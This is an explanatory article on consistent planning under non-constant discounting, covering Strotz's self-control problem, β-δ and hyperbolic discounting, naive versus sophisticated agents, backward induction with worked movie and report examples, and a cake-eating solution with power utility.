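# Consistent planning under non-constant discounting: finding a plan that every future self will follow

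## Why a plan made today may be dropped tomorrow

Consistent planning is a method in economics and decision theory for choosing a course of action over time when the chooser's priorities will change as future dates get closer. For example, someone may decide to start saving next year, then prefer to put it off again when the time comes, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. A person using consistent planning treats such changes of mind as constraints and chooses the best plan that they will actually carry out. Economists also call this the sophisticated solution.

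The subject began with Strotz (1955), who asked in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* whether a person who picks the best plan by today's preferences, and is free to reconsider it later, will keep to it. He found that in general the person will not, even if every forecast behind the plan comes true. Samuelson, Hayek and Allais had alluded to the problem before him, but his formulation is still largely in use, as Tyson (2007) points out in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*.

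### Utility, weights and selves

Utility is a number that measures how good things are for a person at one date, for instance the pleasure of that week's consumption. To compare whole plans, the person multiplies each date's utility by a weight and adds up the results. With time cut into periods, the value of a plan as judged at date t is

U(t) = u(t) + D(1)·u(t+1) + D(2)·u(t+2) + D(3)·u(t+3) + …

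Here u(t+1) is the utility one period ahead and D(1) is its weight. The weights, with D(0) = 1 for the present, make up the discount function. Because the weights multiply the utilities, the sizes of the utilities matter, not just their order. Changing the unit or zero point of the utility scale doesn't change any choice, but stretching one part of the scale more than another can.

D depends only on how far off a date is. Strotz distinguished this delay from any importance the date itself has, using the example of champagne on his birthday, September 26. The birthday makes the champagne worth more to him no matter when he evaluates it, so that effect belongs in u. If the champagne also counts for more as the date approaches, that increase belongs in D. Earlier theories could ignore the difference because they held the present date fixed.

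But the weights are measured from the present, so they change as time passes. Today's chooser puts weight D(1) on next week, while next week's chooser will put weight 1 on it. We can therefore treat the person at each date as a separate chooser, called a self, who has that date's preferences and controls only that date's action. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), describe this as the strategy on which researchers have converged, and Strotz had already called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals". In the basic model, the selves agree on the utility of every date and on the shape of the discount function, and differ only in the date from which they discount.

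### A reversal in numbers

Suppose a person gives utility a weight of 1 this week, 0.5 next week and 0.5 the week after. They can have a reward worth 10 units of utility next week or one worth 15 the week after, but not both. Today, the earlier reward is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the later one 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so they plan to wait. Once next week arrives, the earlier reward is immediate and worth the full 10, while the later one is still a week away and worth 7.5, so they drop the plan and take the earlier reward.

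The choice reverses even though nobody has learned anything in between and the rewards have not changed. Today's self discounts both rewards by half, so it in effect compares 10 with 15, while next week's self compares 10 with half of 15. Today's self prefers to wait for any later reward above 10, but next week's self waits only for one above 20. The plan to wait is therefore dropped when the later reward is between 10 and 20, but both selves would follow a plan to wait for 25.

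Unpleasant tasks produce the same conflict, except that the person switches to the later date instead of the earlier one. O'Donoghue and Rabin ask the reader to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on February 1, but that most people would put the work off if asked on April 1. This is an appeal to introspection, not an experiment. If each hour of work causes one unit of disutility and every future date has weight 0.5, the seven hours count as 3.5 against 4 on February 1, but as 7 against 4 on April 1.

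Earlier and later selves can also disagree about how much to do. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, supposes that effort e brings disutility of e²/2 immediately and a benefit of e later. When planning ahead, a person gives both a weight of 0.5 because both lie in the future, so they maximize 0.5 × (e − e²/2) and choose e = 1. When the time for work comes, the disutility gets full weight and the benefit still gets half, so they maximize 0.5e − e²/2 and choose e = 0.5, half the planned effort.

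That last function is concave, which means that its slope, here 0.5 − e, never rises as e increases. Any local maximum of a concave function is also its overall maximum, so the best choice is where the slope is zero. Without concavity, a zero slope may mark a lesser peak or the bottom of a dip, and the solver has to compare candidates over the whole range. Economists usually assume that the utility of consumption is concave because each further unit adds less than the one before. Strotz's condition for the best plan by today's preferences is that one more unit of consumption should have the same discounted worth at every date. If utility is concave and today's self controls every date, a plan that meets this condition is the best one, because a sum of concave functions with positive weights is also concave. But if today's self controls only the present, later selves' reactions enter the sum,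 and it may not be concave. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), found that in a savings problem of this kind, conditions on slopes can fail to identify the right choice.

### When every plan is confirmed

Strotz also showed that if the weights depend only on delay, only a constant discount rate rules out such reversals. The discount function is then D(s) = kˢ for some number k. He called this the harmony case.

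In 1956 a person divides consumption between 1957 and 1958, giving 1958 a relative weight of D(2)/D(1). When the same person reconsiders the division in 1957, the relative weight on 1958 is D(1)/D(0), which equals D(1). The two selves will agree on every such division only if these ratios are equal, which means D(2) = D(1)². The same comparison between 1958 and 1959, made in 1956 and again in 1958, gives D(3) = D(1)³, and so on for every delay. Conversely, if D(s) = kˢ, moving the present forward by one period multiplies all the remaining weights by 1/k, which changes no ranking.

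Impatience alone therefore does not make someone drop a plan. A very impatient person with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 values the rewards in the example above at 5 and 3.75 today, and at 10 and 7.5 next week. This person plans to take the 10 and does take it. Someone with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.64 values the rewards at 8 and 9.6 today, and at 10 and 12 next week, and so plans to wait and does wait.

Later writers often kept Strotz's conclusion and lost its "if", as Strulik (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*, remarks. The theorem concerns weights that depend on delay alone. Let w(s, t) be the weight that the self at date t puts on date s, with w(t, t) = 1, and allow it to depend on the two dates in any way at all. Burness (1976), in *A Note on Consistent Naive Intertemporal Decision Making*, gave the condition for this wider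 case: there is no conflict if and only if the weight has the form

w(s, t) = σ(s)/σ(t)

for some function σ of the calendar date. It is easy to see why this is enough. The self at t maximizes the sum of σ(s)·u(s) over the remaining dates, divided by σ(t). The divisor is the same for every plan, so all the selves are maximizing the same sum. It is also necessary. For agreement, the self at date 0 and the self at t must give s the same weight relative to t, which means w(s, t)/w(t, t) = w(s, 0)/w(t, 0). Setting σ(s) = w(s, 0) yields the formula.

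A discount rate that varies with the calendar date of the payoff does not cause reversals. Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, gives the example w(s, t) = t/s, where t is the date of judgement and s is the date of the payoff. Judged at date 1, dates 1, 2 and 3 have the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which fall steeply and then flatten out, much like the weights that do cause reversals. But the weight on date 3 is 2/3 of the weight on date 2, whether judged at date 1 or date 2. At date 1, a reward of 10 at date 2 is worth 5 and a reward of 18 at date 3 is worth 6. At date 2 they are worth 10 and 12, so the later reward is still preferred. Discounting for the risk of death is consistent for the same reason. A person of 30 who thinks they are twice as likely to survive to 80 as to 90 will still think so at 70, unless they get news about their health, however sharply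 mortality rises with age.

People drop plans when their discount rate varies with the date of the decision. Someone who discounts all future years at 5 percent when they are 30, and at 10 percent when they are 40, will drop plans even though they apply a constant rate at each age.

None of this contradicts Strotz, who let utility itself depend on the calendar date. Drouhin shows that any consistent set of weights can be rewritten as constant-rate discounting by moving the calendar effects into the utility function u. Whether only constant discounting is consistent therefore depends partly on whether calendar effects are counted in the weights or in u.

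The distinction matters for interpreting evidence. An experimenter who asks people today to choose between rewards now and next week, and then between rewards in four and five weeks, may find them more patient in the second choice. This shows that their rankings today change when both dates move further into the future. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proves that this change implies a conflict between selves only if we also assume that preferences do not change with the calendar. When he questioned students twice, weeks apart, he often found the change without the conflict, or the conflict without the change. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, objects that even this result assumes that the value of a reward does not depend on what comes before and after it. A person who likes wine now and then, but not two days running, may want a glass today and none in ten days' time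 simply because the neighboring days differ, without any conflict between selves. The sum of separate utilities used above excludes such cases unless u(t) takes account of earlier consumption.

### β-δ and hyperbolic discounting

Under non-constant discounting, the discount rate varies with the delay between the decision and the payoff. Most work on it uses one of two families of discount function. Hyperbolic discounting gives a payoff τ periods away the weight (1 + ατ)^(−γ/α), with α and γ positive. The discount rate at delay τ is then γ/(1 + ατ), which falls as τ grows. Psychologists found curves of this shape in experiments, first with animals and later with people.

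β-δ discounting uses the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ discounts each further period at a constant rate, and β, when it is below 1, lowers the whole future relative to the present. This extra weight on the present is present bias. Phelps and Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation might care about its successors, and Laibson applied it in *Golden Eggs* to the selves of a single person because it imitates the early drop of the hyperbola and is far easier to work with. The weights 1, 0.5, 0.5 are the case β = 0.5, δ = 1. The middle three columns of the table use the parameters that Laibson chose for a graph in that article.

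| Delay in periods | Constant rate (δ = 0.97) | Hyperbolic (α = 100,000, γ = 5,000) | β-δ (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99) | β-δ (β = 0.5, δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.562 | 0.594 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.543 | 0.588 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.913 | 0.532 | 0.582 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.501 | 0.543 | 0.5 |

With a constant discount rate, each period of delay reduces a reward's weight by 3 percent. The hyperbolic weight falls by 44 percent over the first period, about 3 percent over the second and 2 percent over the third. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weight falls by about 41 percent over the first period and only 1 percent over each later one, so the conflict between selves comes entirely from the drop between now and the next period. Given a choice between a reward of 10 next period and R one period later, today's self prefers to wait if δR exceeds 10, but next period's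 self waits only if βδR does. The two selves disagree when R lies between 10/δ and 10/(βδ), a range that shrinks to nothing as β approaches 1.

### Naive plans, precommitment and consistent plans

How a person responds to the conflict depends on whether they foresee it and what they can do to prevent it. Suppose they can take an offer only once, for 6 units of utility today, 10 next week or 15 the week after. With the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5, today's self values these at 6, 5 and 7.5.

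A naive agent makes the plan that is best by today's preferences and wrongly expects to follow it. Here the agent passes up the 6 to wait for the 15, then takes the 10 a week later. By the agent's initial preferences, this is the worst of the three outcomes. The agent does not learn from this, at least in the pure form of the model. Each later self makes a new plan and is just as confident that it will be followed.

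A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what later selves will choose and plans around it. (Tyson credits Pollak with the terms naive and sophisticated; other models describe people in between, who expect some present bias in themselves but too little.) Such an agent may precommit, which means binding later selves to today's plan, either absolutely or through a penalty. For example, if taking the 10 next week triggers an immediate loss of 3 units, it is worth only 7 to next week's self, who will wait for the 15. Strotz found everyday cases in insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, and in his own choice to have a nine-month salary paid over twelve months although he could have used the interest. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that only sophisticated people would want such devices, since a naive person expects to follow the plan anyway.

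If today's self can bind later selves without giving anything up, and the future is certain, it can do no better than to precommit, because it then chooses from all feasible plans. But often it cannot precommit, because there may be no way to bind a later self. People who are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities will also make sacrifices to keep their options open, which in Strotz's view is why precommitment is not more common.

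A sophisticated agent who cannot precommit is left with consistent planning. He rejects plans that later selves would abandon and looks for what Strotz called "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Each later action must be one that the self at that date would choose, and this sustainability constraint limits the agent just as a budget does. In the example, it rules out waiting for the 15, since next week's self would take the 10. That leaves 6 today or 10 next week, which today's self values at 6 and 5, so the consistent plan is to take the 6 at once, even though the naive agent ends up with the 10.

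## The backward procedure, step by step

To know which plans the later selves will carry out, a planner has to predict each one's choice, which depends on what the selves after it will do. Only the last self has no successor to predict, so the planner starts at the last date and works back to the first.

### What to fix before solving

This form of the method needs a last period, T, and a list of the dates up to T at which the person acts. The length of the periods is also part of the problem's definition, because a self controls all of its own period and nothing beyond it.

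The solver then describes the state that each self passes to the next. The state must include everything from the past that affects what later selves can do or how much they enjoy it. In a savings problem, this is usually the remaining wealth. In a problem about a single task, it is whether the person has already done the task. If someone enjoys a meal less after eating the same thing the day before, the state must include the previous day's meal as well as the money left for food.

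The solver must also specify what each self controls, usually only the action at its own date. Strotz mentioned an alternative in which the person decides every second period and divides consumption between that period and the next. The same preferences can lead to different plans under these two assumptions, as the first example below shows.

The solver needs w(s, t), the weight that the self at date t puts on date s, for every self. These weights need not depend on delay alone. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) solve a savings problem in which the weights at each age can be any positive numbers. For instance, a person in their model may judge the chance of living from 80 to 90 differently at 40 and at 60 without having learned anything in between.

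The solver must also know whether any self can bind later ones. If one can, for example by putting money in an account locked until retirement, the solver lists this among that self's actions and adds the locked balance to the state. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) treats all such decisions as choices between sets of later options, where a smaller set may be better. Finally, the solver needs a tie-breaking rule, which matters only if some self finds two actions equally good.

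### From the last self to the first

The state at date t is x(t), and the action at that date is a(t). Together they determine the utility u(t) and the next state, x(t+1).

1. Take the last date, T. For every state x that the last self might inherit, find the action that gives the highest u(T) and record it as g(x, T). This rule is the last self's policy function.
2. Go back one date, to T − 1. For every state x and every available action, work out the state that would follow and look up what the last self would do there. Choose the action with the highest u(T−1) + w(T, T−1)·u(T) and record it as g(x, T−1).
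3. Repeat this for T − 2, T − 3 and so on, back to the first date. At each date t, and for every state, choose the action that maximizes U(t) = u(t) + w(t+1, t)·u(t+1) + … + w(T, t)·u(T), subject to a(s) = g(x(s), s) for every later date s.
4. Start from the actual state at the first date and look up the action there. Work out the next state, look up the action for that state, and continue to T. The result is the consistent plan.

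The condition a(s) = g(x(s), s) expresses the sustainability constraint formally. Today's self cannot choose a(s), but can influence that action by changing the state in which the later self will act. Without the constraint, today's self would choose all the actions in U(t) and arrive at the plan that a precommitted agent follows and a naive agent only intends to follow. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, write out the precommitted, naive and sophisticated problems for a gambler deciding when to leave the casino. All three have the same objective, and the sophisticated gambler's problem differs only by the added constraint.

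The procedure solves for every state at each date, even though the plan will pass through only one of them, because today's self compares its actions by what would follow each one, including those it rejects. For example, to decide against spending most of their savings this year, someone has to know what next year's self would do if nearly broke, even though that will never happen.

The sustainability constraint does not bind at the last two dates. The self at T maximizes u(T), and the self at T − 1 puts a single positive weight on u(T), so both prefer the same action at T. Naive and sophisticated agents in the same state therefore act alike at T − 1 and T, and can differ only at T − 2 or earlier. This is why every example of a dropped plan needs at least three dates.

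Gul and Pesendorfer describe the procedure as a process of elimination. They start with all complete plans, each of which specifies what to do in every situation that could arise. They keep the plans that are best for the last self in every situation it could inherit. From those, they keep the plans that are best for the self before it, and so on back to the first self. The plans that remain are the consistent ones, and a person choosing before the first date picks the one they prefer at that time.

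### A coupon for one movie

O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the method with a person who has a coupon for one movie and four Saturdays on which to use it. The local cinema is showing a mediocre movie in week 1, a good one in week 2, a great one in week 3 and a Johnny Depp movie in week 4. Seeing them gives 3, 5, 8 and 13 units of utility on the day. The person can't afford a ticket without the coupon and must use it in week 4 if they still have it. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, each self gives all later Saturdays a weight of 0.5.

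An unused coupon is the only state that requires a decision, so each policy function has one entry. The table reads from top to bottom, in the order the solver fills it in.

| Week | Value of going now | Where waiting really leads | Value of waiting | Sophisticated choice | Naive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | – | – | go | go |
| 3 | 8 | week 4 | 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 | go | go |
| 2 | 5 | week 3 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | go | wait, expecting week 4 |
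| 1 | 3 | week 2 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | go | wait, expecting week 4 |

The sophisticated agent uses the coupon on the first Saturday and sees the mediocre movie. The naive agent skips the first two movies, planning to see the Depp movie, but gives in during week 3 and sees the great one. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the sophisticated agent's reasoning to the unraveling of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Each player will defect in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

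The week-1 self values the four movies at 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5, so it would rather wait for the great movie or the Depp movie than go now. The week-3 constraint rules out waiting for the Depp movie, because the week-3 self prefers 8 to 6.5. The week-2 constraint rules out waiting for the great movie, because the week-2 self prefers 5 to 4. Going in week 2 meets every constraint but is worth only 2.5, so the best plan that meets the constraints is to go now, which is worth 3. The best plan without the constraints is worth 6.5, so commitment is worth 3.5 to the week-1 self. That self would give up any amount of utility less than 3.5 today for a device that made it wait for the Depp movie.

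Not every later self needs to be bound. If only the week-3 self is forced to wait, the week-2 self will compare 5 with 6.5 and wait voluntarily, and the week-1 self gains the full 3.5. If only the week-2 self is forced to wait, the week-3 self still takes the great movie, and the week-1 self gains just 1. Strotz's alternative reading gives the same outcome as forcing only the week-2 self to wait. Suppose the week-1 self decides for weeks 1 and 2 together, and the week-3 self decides for weeks 3 and 4. The week-3 self will go at once, so the week-1 self chooses between 3, 2.5 and 4 and waits for the great movie. The person goes in week 3 instead of week 1, even though their preferences haven't changed.

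An observer could in principle detect these constraints from what the person will pay for. To the week-1 self, a coupon loses value with each Saturday added. It is worth 6.5 if it is valid only in week 4, 4 if it is valid in weeks 3 and 4, because the week-3 self will use it, and 2.5 if it is valid in weeks 2, 3 and 4. Gul and Pesendorfer base their theory on rankings of this kind. Someone who strictly prefers the smaller set of options must expect to choose one of the excluded options if it is available. That expectation may be wrong, so Gul and Pesendorfer call the person sophisticated only if the later choices match it.

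### A report to write

In the companion example, the person has to write a report for work on one of the four Saturdays and misses that day's movie. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever week they write it, so it doesn't affect the choice of week. Each self just wants to minimize the immediate loss from missing the movie, which is 3, 5, 8 or 13 depending on the week.

| Week | Cost of writing now | Where waiting really leads | Cost of waiting | Sophisticated choice | Naive choice |
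|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | – | – | write | write |
| 3 | 8 | week 4 | 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 | wait | wait, expecting week 4 |
| 2 | 5 | week 4 | 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 | write | wait, expecting week 3 |
| 1 | 3 | week 2 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | wait | wait, expecting week 2 |

The sophisticated agent writes the report in week 2. The naive agent always means to write it later, puts it off three times and misses the Depp movie.

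As judged in week 1, writing in weeks 1 to 4 costs 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5. Writing in week 2 has the lowest cost and is also the consistent plan. The sustainability constraints therefore rule out no better plan, and commitment is worth nothing to the week-1 self, even though the selves in weeks 1, 2 and 3 would each prefer a different date. If the person decides a week earlier, all four Saturdays have a weight of 0.5, so the costs are 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 6.5, and the person would like to write in week 1. The week-1 constraint rules this out because the week-1 self would rather wait for week 2. Commitment is therefore worth 1 to the earlier self.

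A partial commitment can do harm. Suppose a colleague makes sure that the week-3 self will write the report if it is still unwritten. The week-2 self now compares a cost of 5 for writing with 0.5 × 8 = 4 for waiting, and waits. The week-1 self foresees this, compares 3 with 4, and writes at once. Its cost is 3, instead of the 2.5 it would have faced if the week-2 self had written. The week-2 self had been willing to write only because it could not rely on the week-3 self. The solver has to run the whole procedure again after adding any device that binds a later self, because the policies of earlier selves may change.

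In both examples the sophisticated agent acts before the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in problems like these, where a person must do something exactly once, the sophisticated agent never acts later than the naive one. A naive agent acts only if acting now is better than acting at any later date. The requirement for a sophisticated agent is weaker, because acting now only has to be better than acting on the date when they would actually act if they waited.

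The sophisticated agent may even act earlier than someone with no present bias. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a person has a paper due after the weekend. Writing it on Friday evening brings a later reward of 12, and writing it on Saturday or Sunday brings 18. Writing also means missing televised sports, which get better each day, so the immediate loss is 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Without present bias, the net values are 9, 10 and 5, so the person would write on Saturday. With β = 0.5, the Saturday self gets 0.5 × 18 − 8 = 1 from writing and 0.5 × (18 − 13) = 2.5 from leaving it to Sunday, so it would wait. The Friday self therefore compares 0.5 × 12 − 3 = 3 from writing now with 2.5 from writing on Sunday, and writes on Friday. It would prefer to write on Saturday, which it values at 5, but the Saturday self would not follow that plan. Being able to commit to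 Saturday would be worth 5 − 3 = 2 to the Friday self.

Hu and Zhou consider whether a naive agent who faces the same problem repeatedly could learn to act like a sophisticated one. In each round, every self expects the later selves to do what they did in the previous round, and chooses its best action accordingly. The last two selves are right from the start, and each round corrects at least one more, so an agent with four dates needs at most two rounds. With the coupon, the person goes in week 3 at first, then in week 2, then in week 1. With the report, the person writes it in week 4 at first and then, alarmed by this, in week 1. In the following round they realize that the week-2 self would write it anyway, and settle on week 2. That last step assumes that they know what the week-2 self would have done, although they had already finished in week 1 of the previous round, so someone who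 learns only from what actually happened might never find out.

### Why one value function is not enough

Following every path to the end for each possible action soon becomes laborious. With a constant discount rate, ordinary dynamic programming avoids this work by storing one number for each state, the value of the best plan from there on. Every earlier self can use that number without looking further ahead.

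Under non-constant discounting, a single number will generally not do, because the self that receives a state and the self that hands it on value it differently. Suppose the self at date t hands on the state x. The later selves follow their policies, which produces utilities u(t+1), u(t+2) and so on up to u(T). The self at t + 1 maximizes

W(x, t+1) = u(t+1) + w(t+2, t+1)·u(t+2) + … + w(T, t+1)·u(T)

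while the self at t values the same state at

C(x, t) = w(t+1, t)·u(t+1) + w(t+2, t)·u(t+2) + … + w(T, t)·u(T).

C(x, t) is the continuation value for the self at t. The utilities in the two sums are identical and only the weights differ. For one sum to be a fixed multiple of the other whatever the utilities are, w(s, t) must equal w(t+1, t)·w(s, t+1) for every later date s. This is the condition for agreement between selves again, and constant-rate discounting meets it. With weights of the form kˢ, C(x, t) is simply k·W(x, t+1), and the whole procedure shrinks to

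W(x, t) = the highest value of u(t) + k·W(x(t+1), t+1) over the available actions.

β-δ discounting does not allow this shortcut, but it requires just one additional function. The selves at t and t + 1 disagree only about how much date t + 1 matters compared with everything after it, so the solver can keep a function V that leaves β out:

g(x, t) = the action that maximizes u(t) + βδ·V(x(t+1), t+1)

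V(x, t) = u(t) + δ·V(x(t+1), t+1), with the action g(x, t)

At the last date, V(x, T) is the highest u(T). The first line determines what the self at t does, so it includes β. The second gives the value of this choice to earlier selves. For them, dates t and t + 1 both lie in the future, so β does not discount t + 1 relative to t. The second line has no maximization because the self at t has already chosen. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the two functions appear as the "current choice specific value function" and the "perceived long run value function". Given one of them and the chosen action, the solver can compute the other, since V(x, t) = [W(x, t) − (1 − β)·u(t)]/β.

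Passing W back instead of V is an easy mistake. In the report example, the week-3 self waits, at a cost of 6.5 by its own weights, but V counts the full cost of 13. The week-2 self should therefore compare 5 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and write the report. If the solver passes back 6.5 instead, the week-2 self compares 5 with half of 6.5, which is 3.25, and waits. The week-1 self then compares 3 with about 1.6 and waits too, so the solution wrongly has the person writing the report in week 4. In effect, the mistaken calculation halves the weight again every week, which is right for a very impatient person with a constant discount rate but not for a person with present bias.

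With more general weights, even V is not enough. Take the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + τ), where τ is the delay, so that the self in week 1 puts weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 on the four Saturdays. In week 3 the person still waits, since 6.5 is less than 8. In week 2, waiting delays the report by two weeks, at a discounted cost of 13/3, or about 4.3, so this self now waits as well. In week 1, waiting delays the report by three weeks, at a discounted cost of 13/4 = 3.25, which is more than 3, so the person writes it at once. The same 13 units in week 4 count as 6.5, 4.3 and 3.25 for the selves in weeks 3, 2 and 1, and no common factor converts each of these numbers into the one before it.

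The solver then has to store the later utilities separately for each date. For each state x at date t, it keeps a list of the utilities at t, t + 1, …, T that result if all selves follow their policies. The first entry is the utility of the action g(x, t), and the rest is copied from the list for the state that action leads to. Each earlier self multiplies the entries by its own weights and adds them up. The list for date t has T − t + 1 entries for every state. If the discount rate becomes constant after the first n periods of delay, n numbers per state are enough, namely the utilities at the next n − 1 dates and one discounted total for the rest. The β-δ model is the case n = 1.

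Groneck and colleagues do something equivalent in their savings problem by calculating the value of wealth at each future age separately for each self that might evaluate it. They point out that under β-δ discounting, the selves at ages h and h + 1 put the same value on wealth from age h + 2 onwards, so separate calculations are unnecessary.

### The plan as an equilibrium between selves

The same procedure solves a game in which the selves are the players, each self's strategy is its policy function, and its payoff is its own weighted sum of utilities. Gul and Pesendorfer trace this approach to Peleg and Yaari, who in 1973 treated each date as a separate player. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each self's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies from every point the game could reach.

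The recorded policies meet this definition because, in every state x, g(x, t) is the best action for the self at t, given what the later selves will do. Each self moves only once, so it is enough to check single-period deviations.

If no self ever faces a tie, this is also the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The last self must take its best action in every state, and without ties there is only one. The self at T − 1 therefore knows what will follow each of its own actions, and again only one is best. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date. It also shows that past actions can affect a choice only through the current state, because the last self has the same best action after any two histories that lead to the same state, and so does every self before it. The equilibrium is therefore Markov, and this does not need to be assumed separately.

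Subgame perfection requires each self's strategy to be a best reply at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Suppose that in the report example the week-1 self expects the selves in weeks 2 and 3 to wait and the week-4 self to write. It then does best to write the report at once, at a cost of 3 instead of 6.5. The later selves have nothing left to decide, so none of them could do better by changing strategy, and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if week 2 did arrive with the report unwritten, the self at that date would write it, since 5 is less than 6.5, so the week-1 self's expectation was wrong. Subgame perfection rules out such an equilibrium, and the backward procedure does so automatically because it solves week 2 before week 1.

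Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973), in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making*, proved an early theorem on when a sophisticated solution exists and is unique. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Internal Conflict & Hyperbolic Discounting* define the sophisticated solution as any subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game between selves. They state that a problem with a finite deadline has exactly one such solution, but this is true only when ties do not matter. O'Donoghue and Rabin ensure uniqueness by assuming that people act when indifferent. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, notes that this assumption selects one equilibrium where there might be several.

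Sarver also gives an example in which the unique answer is hard to believe. The task must be done by a deadline, its immediate cost rises by half each week, and β is again 0.5. Waiting one week costs 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times as much as acting now, so a self will wait if the next self is going to act. Waiting two weeks costs 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125 times as much, so a self will act if the next self is going to wait. The last self must act, so the selves before it alternate between waiting and acting. The person does the task in week 2 if the number of weeks is even and in week 1 if it is odd, so moving the deadline from 20 weeks away to 21 would change what the person does this Saturday. Sarver attributes this partly to subgame perfection, which yields implausible predictions in other games too, and partly to the assumption of a fixed deadline with no uncertainty. Later work by Carroll and colleagues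 drops the deadline and makes the cost uncertain. In their model, the person does the task as soon as its cost falls below a constant threshold.

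## A worked solution: dividing a fixed stock over time

Suppose a person has a fixed stock of something, such as savings that earn no interest, and decides at each date how much of the remainder to consume. Economists call this the cake-eating problem. With a common type of utility function, the backward procedure gives a formula for each self's choice, for any weights and any number of dates. We can then see exactly how a sophisticated agent's spending differs from a naive agent's.

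The state x is the stock that a self inherits. If the self at date h consumes c, it hands on x − c. The type of utility in question is power utility,

u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1−θ)

where θ is a positive number. The formula is undefined at θ = 1, where u(c) = ln c takes its place. The slope of u is c^(−θ), so doubling consumption divides the worth of one more unit by 2^θ. Someone with a high θ wants to consume similar amounts at every date, while someone with a θ near 0 hardly minds consuming nearly everything at once. For θ = 0.5 the utility is 2√c, and for θ = 2 it is −1/c. The negative sign does no harm, because only differences in utility affect choices.

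### The fraction that each self spends

The last self consumes everything it inherits. Going back from there, suppose that each self after date h consumes a fixed fraction of its inheritance, m_t at date t, however large the inheritance is. If the self at date h hands on a stock y, consumption at date t will be q_t·y, where

q_t = (1 − m_(h+1))·(1 − m_(h+2))·…·(1 − m_(t−1))·m_t

is the share of the handed-on stock that the person consumes at t. The first of these shares is just m_(h+1), and together they add up to 1.

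Power utility has the convenient property that u(q·y) = q^(1−θ)·u(y). The continuation value of the handed-on stock is therefore A_h·u(y), with

A_h = the sum of w(t, h)·q_t^(1−θ) over all later dates t.

As before, w(t, h) is the weight that the self at h puts on date t. This self maximizes u(c) + A_h·u(x − c), a sum of two concave functions, so the best choice is where the slope is zero:

c^(−θ) = A_h·(x − c)^(−θ)

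Rearranging gives (x − c)/c = A_h^(1/θ), so the self consumes the fraction

m_h = 1/(1 + A_h^(1/θ)).

The stock x has dropped out, so the self at h also consumes a fixed fraction of whatever it inherits. The self before it therefore also faces later selves who all consume fixed fractions, and the argument can be repeated back to the first date. With log utility, u(q·y) = ln q + ln y. The ln q term doesn't depend on y, so A_h is the sum of the weights, as in the formula with θ = 1.

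A precommitted agent divides the stock so that one more unit of consumption has the same discounted value at every date, so consumption at t is w(t, h)^(1/θ) times consumption at h. Since consumption across all dates adds up to the stock, the agent consumes the fraction 1/(1 + the sum of w(t, h)^(1/θ) over later dates t) of it at date h. A naive agent uses the same formula but recalculates at each date with that date's weights and the remaining stock.

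### A stock of 100 over three periods

The example uses a stock of 100, dates 0, 1 and 2, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and θ = 2.

1. The self at date 2 consumes everything, so m_2 = 1.
2. The self at date 1 gives date 2 a weight of 0.5, so A_1 = 0.5 and m_1 = 1/(1 + √0.5) = 0.586. Dates 1 and 2 therefore get shares of 0.586 and 0.414 of what the self at date 0 hands on.
3. For the self at date 0, A_0 = 0.5/0.586 + 0.5/0.414 = 2.061. Its square root is 1.436, so m_0 = 1/2.436 = 0.411.

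The sophisticated agent consumes 41.1 first, which leaves 58.9. The self at date 1 consumes 34.5 of this and leaves 24.4 for the last date. The naive agent consumes 100/(1 + 2√0.5) = 41.4 first and plans to consume 29.3 at each of the other two dates. At date 1 it instead consumes 34.3, which leaves 24.3 for the last date.

| θ | Precommitted plan | Naive path | Sophisticated path |
|---|---|---|---|
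| 0.5 | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 66.7, 26.7, 6.7 | 69.0, 24.8, 6.2 |
| 1 (log utility) | 50, 25, 25 | 50, 33.3, 16.7 | 50, 33.3, 16.7 |
| 2 | 41.4, 29.3, 29.3 | 41.4, 34.3, 24.3 | 41.1, 34.5, 24.4 |

The sophisticated agent spends more at the start than the naive agent when θ = 0.5, the same when θ = 1, and slightly less when θ = 2.

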